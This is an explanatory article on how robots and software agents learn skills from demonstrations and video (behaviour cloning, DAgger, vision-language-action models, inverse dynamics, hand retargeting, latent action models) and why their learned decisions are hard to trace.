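# How robots and AI agents learn from video and from each other, and why their decisions are hard to trace

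## What does it mean for a machine to learn by watching, and for its decision to be opaque?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acquires a skill from recordings of someone performing it, rather than from rules written by a programmer. A person steers a robot arm through a task many times, or wears a camera while doing the task by hand, and a training procedure turns the recordings into a controller. Software agents learn in a similar way from the recorded behaviour of other agents, and some learn by playing games against copies of themselves. All of these methods store the skill as a very large set of numbers in a neural network. Someone who watches the system act usually cannot say what made it act that way, even with access to those numbers.

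### An arm, an egg and a carton

Packing eggs is a convenient example because robots have done it. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from the company Physical Intelligence that takes six eggs out of a bowl, places them in the open slots of a carton and closes the lid. The eggs are slippery, the right grip depends on how each one lies in the bowl, and closing the carton takes both arms.

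An *observation* is the information the robot has at a given moment, which for π0 consists of two or three camera images, a typed instruction and the current joint angles. An *action* is a command to the motors, such as to move the wrist slightly or close the gripper. The *policy* is the learned function that turns an observation into the robot's next action. Researchers write it as π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o. The policy learns from *demonstrations*, which are recorded performances of the task.

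In modern systems the policy is a *neural network*, which does arithmetic in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the output to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the robot works. π0 has 3.3 billion weights. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its *activations*, and these change with every new camera image. If the gripper is a centimetre too far left and the arm corrects for it, the activations must have contained that information somewhere, but it isn't labelled.

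The simplest tool for finding it is a *linear probe*. A researcher records the activations at thousands of moments, notes whether the gripper was holding an egg at each one, and fits a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the answer. If the sum also predicts well at moments left out of the fitting, the network carries the information in a form that is easy to extract. This doesn't show that the policy uses the information. A probe could probably also predict the colour of the tablecloth, which may have no influence on where the robot puts the egg.

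### Copying a demonstrator and earning a reward

The most direct way to train a policy from demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*: supervised learning in which the correct output for each observation is whatever the demonstrator did. The recordings supply pairs of an observation oᵢ and an action aᵢ, and training searches for the weights θ that

maximise Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ).

This is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.2 to the wrist movement that the demonstrator made over the third egg. The natural logarithm of 0.2 is about −1.6. If a change of weights raises the probability to 0.6, the logarithm rises to about −0.5. Training makes a great many small changes of this sort, each a compromise across many recorded moments. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (Feng, Li and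 colleagues, 2026) gives essentially this objective as the common formulation for current robot policies, and adds that ordinary video of people contains no robot actions to use as aᵢ.

The formula scores a policy only on how closely it matches the demonstrators' movements, including their irrelevant habits. A broken egg affects the score only through the movements that led to it. Differences between demonstrators also cause problems. If half of them grasp the egg from the left and half from the right, a policy that can output only a single compromise movement will aim between the two. In their paper on *π0.7*, a later system from the same company, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) warn of this averaging when the data mix different strategies and levels of skill. To address it, they annotate each recording with its speed, its quality on a scale of 1 to 5 and any mistakes, so that an operator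 can later ask for fast, high-quality, error-free work.

π0 handles multiple ways of doing a task through flow matching. The network starts from random numbers and shifts them, in ten small steps, into a plausible movement, so that it can produce a left grasp on one run and a right grasp on another. This has an awkward consequence for anyone who asks why the arm went left. Part of the true answer may be the random draw.

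*Reinforcement learning* needs no demonstrator. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more probable, with the aim of maximizing the expected total. For the arm, the reward might be 1 whenever an unbroken egg comes to rest in a slot and 0 otherwise. Because the data come from the policy's own attempts, they include its own mistakes. This method takes many attempts, and when a reward arrives late, it is hard to tell which of several hundred movements led to it. The two methods are easy to combine. The training data for π0.7, for example, include recordings of policies already trained with reinforcement learning, including their failed attempts.

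### Why small copying errors grow

Early work on behaviour cloning ran into a problem with human demonstrations. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau presented ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a vehicle from camera images. Competent drivers keep to the road, so recordings of their driving contain almost no examples of steering back from the verge for a network to learn from. Each small steering error makes the next image a little less like the training images, which makes the next error more likely. Researchers call this *compounding error*. In the egg example, a single grasp that lands slightly off can make the egg roll to a position that appears in none of the demonstrations.

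*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound on the added cost of a cloned policy's mistakes. Let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the demonstrator's action, averaged over the situations the demonstrator encounters. If the task lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, the policy's expected total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most εT². The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, with a probability of about ε at each. In the worst case, it adds at most 1 to the cost of every remaining step, and there are at most T of those.

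For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the ceiling is εT² = 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, out of a possible 100. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the figure would be εT = 0.1. So a policy that copies correctly 99.9% of the time can do up to a hundred times worse than its error rate suggests. The expected loss can be lower than the ceiling; it is about 4.9 if every step from the first mistake onwards adds 1 to the loss. But in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point to problems where the loss does grow with the square of T. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the ceiling to 40, but raises εT only to 0.2.

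To get near the linear figure, the learner has to train on the situations that it reaches itself. The procedure that Ross and colleagues proposed, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let that policy run, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add these pairs to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat.

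The arm now has examples of what to do about an egg that has rolled away, but the guarantee is weaker than the comparison of 10 with 0.1 suggests. The extra cost is at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can correct the mistake within a few steps, u is small. But the expert can't repair a broken egg, and in the worst case u is as large as T, so the bound again grows with the square of T. The ε in this bound also differs from the earlier one. It measures errors in the situations the learner itself gets into, where 0.001 may be a good deal harder to achieve.

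DAgger needs an expert to correct the robot's mistakes. Black and colleagues instead train first on over 10,000 hours of varied robot data, which contain mistakes and recoveries, and then on a smaller set of clean demonstrations. Policies trained only on the clean set were brittle and did not reliably recover from mistakes.

The 2010 analysis treats an action as either right or wrong, which suits the buttons of a game controller better than a robot's joints. A joint angle never matches the demonstrator's exactly, so there is a small error at every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in this setting the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the machine is stable and would settle down after a nudge, because the machine and its imperfect policy form a feedback loop. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range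 of situations avoid the problem, and preliminary evidence suggests that more complex policies may avoid it too. For discrete actions, a change in the training loss may eliminate the extra error on longer tasks, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), but that result does not carry over to continuous control.

### Vision-language-action models

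π0 and π0.7 are both *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs. To build one, engineers take a network already trained on images and text from the internet, and train it further to output robot motion from camera images and an instruction. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, note that this further training is typically behaviour cloning. In π0 the image-and-text part accounts for 3 billion weights, and a smaller part of 300 million, the "action expert", produces the movements.

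A VLA usually outputs a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk. A π0 chunk has 50 actions, and since the robot can carry out up to 50 a second, one chunk may cover only a second of motion. Often the robot executes only the first part before the network computes a new chunk from fresh images. Explaining why the gripper opened therefore means going back to the observation that produced the chunk, which may have been recorded most of a second earlier.

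Chunks also reduce compounding error, though engineers relied on them for some time before anyone had worked out why they help. The benefit seems to come from predicting the demonstrator's action from past states. Chunks also cut the number of separate decisions (100 actions in chunks of 50 need only two), which is the more obvious explanation, but the benefit does not strictly depend on this. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares chunked policies with "delayed" policies, which choose each action from an older observation but make a new choice at every step. The delayed policies make as many decisions as an ordinary policy, yet they perform about as well as the chunked ones.

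### What "why did it do that?" can ask

Suppose the arm puts a brown egg in the left-hand carton and someone asks why. They may be asking what computation sent the arm left, including which activations were involved and which part of the camera image produced them. Answering would mean identifying the parts of the network responsible and showing that changing them changes the movement.

The question can also be where in the training data a behaviour came from. Kareer and colleagues tested this with a robot that placed eggs in cartons. Their robot recordings showed eggs going into cartons in no particular order. Sorting by colour appeared only in the human data, about five hours of video from people wearing cameras. A policy trained on the robot data alone put 57% of eggs in the correct carton, which the researchers describe as random placement. Adding the human video raised the figure to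 78%, so the sorting came from that video. This is about as clear as such answers get, because the researchers deliberately kept the two sources separate and trained with and without the human video. It still explains only the policy's tendency to sort, not why a particular egg went into the correct carton, since random placement also gets more than half of them right. Black and colleagues, who trained π0 on 10,000 hours of mixed data, say that which kinds of data help most remains an open problem.

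Most people who ask why an egg went left would want a reason they recognise, such as "it's brown, and brown eggs go on the left". That reason could be true of the policy, but it could also fit every egg anyone has tested while the network responds to something correlated with colour, such as size. Knowing that the sorting came from the human video doesn't show whether the network uses colour or something else, and neither would a full list of activations unless somebody could interpret them.

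The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that matters for knowing the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if knowing all those elements is impossible for the kind of being that person is. π0 easily meets this definition. Someone doing one multiplication a second, and using each weight only once, would need about a century to work through the network for perhaps a second of movement. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, includes a time limit in the definition, so that a process is opaque if the responsible person cannot survey its steps soon enough for the decision at hand.

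Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers Humphreys's definition too narrow, because having too many steps to check by hand is only part of what makes a method opaque. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition seems more useful for robots, because it allows for partial progress and explains why a complete printout of the activations would leave the egg's placement about as puzzling as before. Accounts that follow Humphreys mostly attribute the difficulty to the observer's limits, but Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some cases in simulation and machine learning do not arise from those limits at all. If he is right, better-trained observers will not help with those cases.

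In *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity. A company or a state may keep a system secret. The person examining it may lack the expertise to read code. Or the opacity may come from the method itself, because machine learning fits a very large number of parameters together to a very large amount of data, and the result need not resemble the steps of human reasoning. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and a competent engineer can supply the missing expertise. Robots and agents that learn by watching raise the third problem, which remains even when the engineer has every weight of the egg-packing policy and every hour of its training data. Nobody chose those weights to be readable, and a single activation can help represent several unrelated things at once.

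## How can actions be recovered from a video that shows only movement?

A video of someone packing eggs supplies the observations that behaviour cloning needs, but not the actions. It doesn't record the muscle commands that moved the hand, how hard the fingers pressed, or what the skin felt. It also doesn't show whether a fingertip that covers part of the egg in the image was touching it. Even a complete record of the muscle commands would not help a robot directly, because its joints and motors are arranged differently from a person's joints and muscles.

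Researchers compute an action label for each frame and train on the labels as if a demonstrator had recorded them. The label may be an inferred command, a reconstructed 3D path of the hand, or the path of a few points across the image.

### Inferring the command from its effect

An *inverse dynamics model* estimates which action led from one observation to the next, written p(a_t | o_t, o_{t+1}). If the gripper is open in one image and closed in the next, the model should give a high probability to "close the gripper". Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, built an imitation method on this idea:

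1. The agent takes random actions and records each one together with the states before and after it.
2. A network M_θ trains on these records by maximum likelihood, maximising Πᵢ p_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁).
3. The agent receives demonstrations that consist of states alone. For each pair of consecutive states, the network's most probable action becomes the missing label ãᵢ.
4. Ordinary behaviour cloning trains a policy on the pairs (sᵢ, ãᵢ).

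The agent can complete the first two steps before seeing any demonstration, perhaps somewhere safe, and reuse the network for many tasks. But an arm that moves at random will rarely pick up an egg, so the network gets few examples of the transitions that matter most. Torabi and colleagues therefore add an optional loop in which the agent runs its new policy, records what happens, and retrains both the network and the policy. This resembles DAgger but needs no expert, because the agent has a record of the commands it sent.

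Different commands can have the same visible effect. A motor pressing gently on a closed lid and one pressing hard produce the same two images, so the network cannot learn to tell the two commands apart from images alone. A larger difficulty is that the network models only one body. Torabi and colleagues train it on the agent's own states and then apply it to the demonstrator's, which makes sense only if the two bodies are comparable. The survey *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) describes a version that uses pairs of images instead of states. If that version were trained only on images of the robot's own gripper, it would still have no examples of a human hand.

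Video games avoid this difficulty because every player controls the same character with the same keys. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI used this to train an agent on Minecraft videos in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022). They trained an inverse dynamics model on a small amount of play with recorded keys and mouse movements, used it to label the actions in a far larger collection of online videos, and then trained a policy to imitate the labelled play. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) explains that labelling is easier than playing because the labelling model can use frames from after the action, while the policy has only past frames. For example, the labelling model can tell that a player pressed the jump key from the jump in the next few frames.

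The policy used the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls at 20 steps a second, and its input covered only the last 6.4 seconds of play. The videos had no common goal, so the policy did the kinds of things Minecraft players do without working toward any one goal. After further training with both imitation and reinforcement learning, it could perform tasks that Baker and colleagues describe as impossible to learn by reinforcement learning from scratch.

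Baker and colleagues also list computer use among the fields where public video lacks action labels, and projects such as VideoAgentTrek and Watch and Learn apply the approach to recordings of people using ordinary software. Screen recordings suit it well because the person in a spreadsheet tutorial and the agent that learns from it both use a pointer and a keyboard, so the agent doesn't have to translate the actions to a different body. The model compares successive screens and infers a click at a certain position or a piece of typed text. Some actions, such as copying a cell to the clipboard, may leave no visible change from which to infer them. Other ambiguities do little harm, such as whether the person saved a file with a menu click or a keyboard shortcut, since the agent can save the file either way.

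### Reconstructing the hand in three dimensions

A person cracking eggs presses no keys that could be recorded as actions, so researchers usually reconstruct the path of the hand and treat that as the action. *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes VITRA, a system that does this for *egocentric video*, meaning video from a camera worn by the person doing the task.

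VITRA first estimates the camera's field of view and tracks the camera's position and orientation through the clip. A hand-reconstruction network fits a standard model of the human hand to each frame, which gives the wrist's position and orientation and the angles of 15 finger joints. Combining the two results gives the hand's position in the room instead of in the image. Software then smooths the hand's path and removes outliers.

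The camera has to be tracked because a worn camera moves with its wearer. Write the wrist's pose at frame t as a matrix W_t. Its motion since the first frame is then

ΔW = W₀⁻¹W_t,

which removes the starting pose and leaves the change. The formula requires both poses to be in the same coordinates, and a moving camera supplies each of them in different ones. If H_t is the wrist's pose relative to the camera and C_t is the camera's pose in the room, the correct value is W_t = C_t H_t.

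This example uses only sideways distances and assumes that nothing rotates, so the matrices reduce to addition. At the start, the camera is at 0 cm and the wrist is 20 cm to its right. Over the next half second, the person moves their wrist 5 cm right, towards the carton, while leaning 8 cm right. The wrist is now at 25 cm in the room and the camera is at 8 cm, so the wrist is 17 cm to the right of the camera.

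- Without correction, the label is 17 − 20 = −3 cm: move left.
- With correction, it is (8 + 17) − (0 + 20) = +5 cm: move right.

A robot with a fixed camera that trained on the uncorrected label would learn to pull away from the carton. Turning the head can cause a larger error than leaning. If the head turns 10 degrees, a stationary hand half a metre away shifts by nearly 9 cm in the camera's coordinates. The correction also depends on how accurately the software tracks the camera. If it estimated the lean at 6 cm instead of 8, the label would be +3 cm, which has the right direction but is 40% too short.

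VITRA's own labels describe the wrist's motion between consecutive frames rather than since the first frame, but they need the same correction. Better hardware can supply much of what VITRA has to estimate. *Steertuning Policies from a Few Human Videos* (Yan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses smart glasses that report the poses of the head and each wrist, along with 21 landmarks on each hand. It then expresses all of this data relative to the camera's pose in the last frame before the policy has to predict an action.

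The path of a hand through an hour of kitchen video must be split into separate actions before it can serve as demonstrations, because the video has no labels showing where each action begins and ends. VITRA cuts the video where the wrist slows down, because people tend to slow down between actions. It then draws the hand's path on eight frames from each clip and has GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model, describe the action. Li and colleagues obtained about a million clips this way, with 26 million frames in total, or roughly a second of action per clip.

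The researchers tested the automatic cutting by placing a rendered hand about 20 cm from an object and having a model trained on the automatically cut clips reach for it. The predicted fingers came within 8.8 cm of the object on average, against 14.1 cm for a model trained on clips built from the human annotations that came with the videos. The researchers attribute this to the annotations, which often lacked exact start and end times or described larger or smaller units of action than the robot needed.

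Hand-movement labels remain noisy, some parts more than others. In *ACE-Ego-0*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call these labels "pseudo-actions" and give more weight to the parts they trust more. Wrist position gets full weight. Wrist rotation and hand closing get less, because the camera often can't see the fingers properly. The training also discounts sudden jumps that a real hand would not make. Robot recordings, which come from sensors, supply the main training signal.

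### Fitting the path to a robot's joints

*Retargeting* turns the motion of a human hand into joint angles for a robot hand. A common version compares vectors between landmarks, such as the one from the wrist to the tip of the thumb. The software looks for the robot joint angles q_t that minimise

Σᵢ sᵢ ‖α vᵢʰ − vᵢʳ(q_t)‖² + β ‖q_t − q_{t−1}‖²,

within the limits of the joints. Here vᵢʰ is a vector on the human hand and vᵢʳ the corresponding vector on the robot's. The factor α allows for a difference in size, sᵢ gives some vectors more weight than others, and the β term discourages jerks. Li, Deng and colleagues use this formula for the gloves with which their operators steer the robot.

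VITRA first learns from videos to predict human hand motion as 102 numbers per time step (for each hand, six for the wrist and 45 for the finger joints). The researchers then match each joint of the robot hand to the nearest human one, ignore the leftover human joints, and train the model further on about 1,200 demonstrations by the robot itself. Because the matching is approximate, this last stage has to correct its errors.

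It seems to do so fairly well. Average success was 71% on familiar objects and 65% on unfamiliar ones in front of new backgrounds. For comparison, the team also trained a policy on the same clips using *latent actions*, learned codes for what changed between frames, instead of the hand paths. That policy succeeded 46% of the time on familiar objects and failed all 64 trials with unfamiliar ones. Li, Deng and colleagues suspect that the codes mixed the hand's motion with changes in the background. They tested only one way of learning the codes and mention newer ones that try to exclude background changes.

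Matching the shape of a hand doesn't guarantee a grip. The formula above has no term for the egg, so fingers that pass through the shell or stop just short of it could still satisfy the formula. In *Do as I Do*, Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues (2026) try to get a usable grip from ordinary videos, including internet clips, by reconstructing the object as well as the hand.

Their system builds a 3D model of the object from one frame and keeps that shape fixed. In each later frame, it generates 25 candidate poses for the object, discards the scattered ones, and picks from the remaining clusters by how well the object's outline fits the image. It then adjusts the distance between the object and the hand, because different networks estimate their sizes and depths and the estimates may not agree.

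The retargeting takes place in a physics simulator. Starting from a path that matches only the fingertips, the software tries 1,024 variations of the robot's commands, simulates three seconds of each, and shifts towards those that keep the object close to its reconstructed path. It repeats this up to 32 times before moving on by half a second. This is a search for one good sequence of commands, and no policy is trained. Three additions help with bad reconstructions:

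- Before the motion starts, the simulator holds the object still while the robot hand finds a grip.
- Random pushes rule out grips that work only by balancing the object on the fingertips.
- A penalty applies when the hand should be touching the object and isn't, or when the object should be resting on a surface and isn't.

Together they raised the success rate on 655 reconstructed motions from 25% to 71%, and most of the gain came from the pause for finding a grip. An attempt counted as a success if the simulated object stayed, on average, within 10 cm and about 29 degrees of the reconstructed path, so a robot hand that takes the egg to the wrong place still succeeds if the reconstruction put the egg there.

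Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *C2Dex* by running *Do as I Do* on videos for which the object's true motion is known. With thresholds of 10 cm and 29 degrees, it succeeded on 3 of 45 clips from one collection and none of 30 from another. A looser limit on rotation raised these counts to 8 and 3. The clips are not the ones behind the 71% figure, and Ren and colleagues were promoting their own system, so the gap may overstate the effect of reconstruction errors. Still, the choice of clips is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Their own system succeeded on 26 and 8 clips under the looser limit, so it also failed on most of the second collection.

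### Where reinforcement learning repairs the motion

C2Dex corrects the remaining physical errors with *residual* reinforcement learning. It uses the retargeted path as a reference, and a policy learns in simulation what corrections to add. The policy's reward is higher when the object and the hand stay close to their intended paths, when the fingers keep their contacts and when the motion is smooth. If the reference leaves a finger 5 mm away from the egg, the policy can learn to close that finger a little further. Once the corrected motion works, C2Dex keeps the motion and discards the policy.

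In the real-robot trials, someone put the object in the right place by hand, and the robot then replayed these motions without using its cameras. Ren and colleagues judged those trials by eye and report no success rate. The repair stage therefore produces a demonstration rather than a skill that can adapt to an egg in a different place.

Reinforcement learning also can't make up for a reference in which the hand touches the wrong part of the object. C2Dex estimates the contact points by combining evidence from many frames, assuming that a finger holding an object stays at the same spot on its surface. Estimating contact separately in each frame instead reduced successes on the first collection from 26 of 45 to 8.

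*Gen2Dex* (Qiu and Wang, 2026) applies the same kind of repair to generated videos, in which no person performed the task. It starts with a simulated scene, uses a video generator to add a human hand performing the task, and retargets the hand's motion to the robot as the reference. Because the scene is simulated, the objects' shapes and starting positions are known exactly, which removes one source of error. However, the generated motion is not constrained by physics, so the repair stage has more to correct.

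### Following points across the image

A point's path in pixels is easier to obtain as a label because it requires no hand model or depth. Tracking software takes a point on the egg in one frame and finds the same point in each later frame. Feng and colleagues describe several uses for such paths in their survey. A system called ATM learns to predict where many points will move next, and these predictions guide the robot. Magma draws the paths onto the images as visual marks for a model to learn from. A0 focuses on where contact occurs and how the contact point moves afterwards, which is much the same for a hand or a gripper.

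The movement of pixels doesn't determine a motor command, because a point that moves up the image may belong to an egg that someone is lifting or to one that is rolling away across the table. Camera motion also distorts the tracks, as it did the wrist labels, since every point in the image shifts when the head turns. Systems of this kind therefore mostly use point tracks as an additional training signal. Unlike the reconstruction in *Do as I Do*, though, point tracks don't require a rigid object, so they should work better for a cloth or a bag.

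### What a person can still check

Once a hand or object path is drawn over the original video, anyone can see whether it follows the real one. Paliwal and colleagues evaluated their object tracker this way on 150 everyday videos that had no true measurements to compare against. Three people watched each video with the output of the new tracker and an older one drawn over it. They preferred the new tracker 67% of the time and the older one 18%, with the rest ties. All three agreed on 75% of the videos, which suggests that judgements by eye are consistent enough to be useful.

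They are less useful for depth. If the software places a hand too far from the camera and makes it correspondingly too large, it covers the same pixels as the real one. The error is visible only when the reconstruction is viewed from the side, and even then a single camera may not provide enough information to tell which distance is right. Paliwal and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their own method, because it makes touching an object hard to distinguish from passing in front of it. Point tracks are the easiest labels to check because they record only positions in the image, but for the same reason even a perfect track does not establish depth or force.

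Inverse dynamics labels vary more in how easy they are to check. An inferred keystroke is easy to read, and an engineer can replay it in the game or spreadsheet and compare the result with the video. An inferred motor command for a robot arm is just a number, and an engineer has to run it on the arm to check it. Simulation repair also makes checking harder, because the final motion comes partly from the person and partly from the optimiser. To find out why a finger bends as it does, an engineer has to compare the paths from before and after the repair.

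Checking labels also takes time, and most internet video isn't useful enough to justify it. Of 2,000 ten-second clips that Paliwal and colleagues drew from a collection already filtered for hands touching objects, only 187 contained meaningful manipulation and 83 passed their quality check. People could verify the 500 robot motions they eventually produced, but VITRA's million clips are too many to check by hand. Engineers would probably notice an error like the −3 cm label in the example above only after a robot had started pulling away from cartons. They could then search the data for clips in which the wearer leans while reaching, correct the labels and retrain the robot. If it stopped pulling away, the labels would be the likely cause.

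## How can a system learn from video when no action is ever labelled?

A *latent action model* learns its own action labels from video. It compares two frames and produces a *latent action*, a short code z for what changed between them. Nobody specifies in advance what each value of the code means, as people do for keystrokes, hand paths and point tracks. The basic method also needs no hand model, depth estimate or record of keystrokes.

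### Squeezing a change into a code

Two networks train together. The encoder receives two frames, say o, with an egg in the bowl, and o′, with the egg in the air a moment later, and outputs z. The decoder receives o and z and has to rebuild o′:

z = encoder(o, o′), ô′ = decoder(o, z).

Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average, over all pairs of frames, of

‖ô′ − o′‖²,

the squared difference between the rebuilt frame and the real one, added up over the pixels. The encoder has the same inputs as an inverse dynamics model but no recorded action to match. The loss rewards z only for helping the decoder.

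If z had room for a whole picture, the encoder could copy o′ into it, and the loss would fall to zero without either network learning anything about movement. Designers therefore keep z small. *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses frames of 320 by 240 pixels, which is 230,400 numbers in colour, and a code of 32 numbers. The decoder can already take the bowl, the table and the carton from the first frame, so the 32 numbers are best used for what that frame doesn't show, such as the hand closing on the egg and lifting it.

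Many designs narrow the code further by making it discrete. The encoder's output is replaced by the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook. With 8 entries in the codebook and four entries per code, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible codes, or 12 bits for everything that happened between the frames. A language model can predict a discrete code the way it predicts a word. However, slightly different movements share a code, and Feng and colleagues consider it an open question whether such compressed codes can represent the movements of a many-jointed hand. Researchers still disagree about whether codes should be discrete. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that continuous codes with more capacity predicted real actions better and led to better policies.

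### From codes to motor commands

A code can't drive a motor. *Segment to Focus* (2026) describes the standard route from one to the other:

1. Train the encoder and decoder on all the unlabelled video.
2. Let the encoder label the video with codes, and train a policy by behaviour cloning to output the code from the current frame alone.
3. Take a small set of recordings that include real motor commands, and train a translator d from codes to commands.

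The robot then runs the policy followed by the translator. It doesn't use the encoder, which needs a second frame that hasn't happened yet. The labelled set can be small because it is only needed to match codes to robot actions. If one code reliably goes with lifting, a few recordings of the robot lifting things should be enough to match that code to the robot's lifting actions.

The two-network design comes from LAPO, which Schmidt and Jiang published in 2023. Earlier methods had used a similar bottleneck but combined it with policy learning or recurrent networks. Genie (Bruce and colleagues, 2024) made the codes discrete and used them as controls, with a separate model generating the next frame according to the chosen code. LAPA, also from 2024, applied the idea to vision-language-action models. It first trains the model to predict codes for videos, which in one version included about 220,000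 clips of people handling objects. It then trains the same model on real robot actions instead of adding a separate translator.

### A curtain that moves more than the hand

None of this guarantees that the code describes the demonstrator's action. Zhang and colleagues replaced the neural networks with linear maps so that they could work out the best possible solution exactly. In support of the method, they found that if the demonstrator causes every change in the image and the code is large enough, the code captures the actions completely, even though training never used an action label.

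If other things move too, the linear model becomes principal component analysis, a standard technique that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. A code of d numbers keeps the top d directions, and the remaining loss is the total variance along the others.

Suppose that a hand reaches for eggs in front of an open window with a curtain. Let h be the change in the image due to the hand, with variance 1, and c the change due to the curtain, with variance 4. The two are independent, and z is a single number. The decoder makes the best linear guess it can from z:

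| What z stores | Error in the hand | Error in the curtain | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| h + c | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training therefore ends with a code for the curtain's movement. The curtain's size also contributes, because the loss adds up errors over pixels and the curtain fills more of them than the hand. The translator in the third step then receives a number that carries no information about the hand, so the best it can do is output the average movement for every scene. A code of two numbers would hold both changes, and the translator could learn to ignore the curtain's. But the policy would still be trained to predict, from one frame, which way a curtain is about to blow.

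Zhang and colleagues show that the code z carries less information about the action when the action is predictable from the first frame, as it often is with skilled demonstrators. If the person always reaches left when the egg is on the left, the decoder can predict the reach without z. Their analysis suggests that videos in which people act with some randomness are better for learning the code than clean demonstrations.

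*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for the linear case. The decoder gets the old background from o, but it can get information about the new one only through the code z. So if the background varies in every direction that the observation can register, every lowest-loss solution encodes some information about the background in z.

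They also tested LAPA itself, using pairs of videos that show the same motion with different robot arms drawn in. The encoder received a first frame with arm A and a second frame with arm B. The decoder then received the first frame with arm A and the resulting code. If the code had stored only the motion, the decoder would have drawn arm A in its new position, but its output looked more like arm B. The output matched arm A's true next frame 7.3 decibels worse than an ordinary reconstruction would, which is roughly five times the squared error. It matched arm B's next frame only 1.9 decibels worse. The code had evidently carried over much of the second frame's appearance. Such leakage may also be why the VITRA team's latent-action policy failed with unfamiliar objects.

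Action labels help if they are used while the system is still learning its codes. In the curtain example, we can add to the loss a penalty of μ times the error in predicting the hand's movement from z. The hand code then has a loss of 4 and the curtain code a loss of 1 + μ, so the hand code is better whenever μ is above 3. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) reports that LAPO struggled to learn useful codes from videos with distracting movement. A modified version called LAOM doubled its performance but did not reach the level of training without distractors. Using 2.5% of the true action labels while learning the codes improved results significantly. This is evidence against the usual practice of adding labels only in the last step, when it is too late to fix a code that tracks the curtain. *Segment to Focus* tries to solve the problem without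 using action labels in the first stage.

### Changing what the decoder has to rebuild

Lee and colleagues split the disturbance into two factors: how often the background changes, and how much the representation of the image shifts when it does. If the curtain moves in half of the frame pairs and shifts the representation by a squared distance of 8 each time, the product is 0.5 × 8 = 4, as in the table. Nobody can change how often curtains move in old videos, but the networks can work on a different representation. If the same movement shifts that representation by a squared distance of only 1, the product falls to 0.5, which is less than the hand's variance (assuming that stays at 1).

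That is why researchers replace pixels with the output of a pretrained image network. Lee and colleagues found that a latent action model built on one such network, DINOv2, attended to the parts of the scene that mattered for manipulation. *Learning Skills from Action-Free Videos* (Fang, Hung and colleagues, 2025) removes appearance altogether, using codes that summarise optical flow, the movement of each pixel from frame to frame, over a stretch of video.

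*WALA* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines image features with geometry. Its encoder receives the current frame together with the changes in features and in estimated depth at four later moments, and its decoder predicts those same changes. Static scenery cancels out before it reaches the code. The code has 32 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, about a thousand times as many numbers as in *DreamDojo*. That is enough room for both the hand and the curtain, so the choice of prediction target probably filters out more here than the size of the code does.

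WALA's second stage trains the robot's policy, which produces latent actions from the current images and the instruction. Three losses act on them:

- They should match what the frozen encoder computes from the real future.
- The decoder should be able to predict the coming changes from them.
- On robot recordings, an "action head" should be able to turn them into the demonstrated commands.

Training on human video leaves out the third loss. The action head's only input is the latent actions, so any camera information that affects the robot's movement has to pass through them. In simulated tabletop tasks, WALA succeeded 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.2% for the best earlier method. Two older latent-action methods, which Liu and colleagues reran themselves, scored 45.6% (Moto) and 51.2% (UniVLA). On a second benchmark, a variant of WALA scored 92.33%, about the same as an existing system's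 92.24%.

*GeoLAM* (Xie, Tian and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task of rebuilding the image and adds a second task, predicting motion. The researchers train on 19,860 hours of human video without action labels. A separate, already trained network follows points through each clip and estimates how far they moved in three dimensions, how they moved in the image and how surfaces turned. A small network then has to predict these estimates from the code, so training penalises any code that leaves out this information. To reduce the effect of camera motion, the researchers subtract the median movement of all the points, which leaves mainly the movement of hands and objects.

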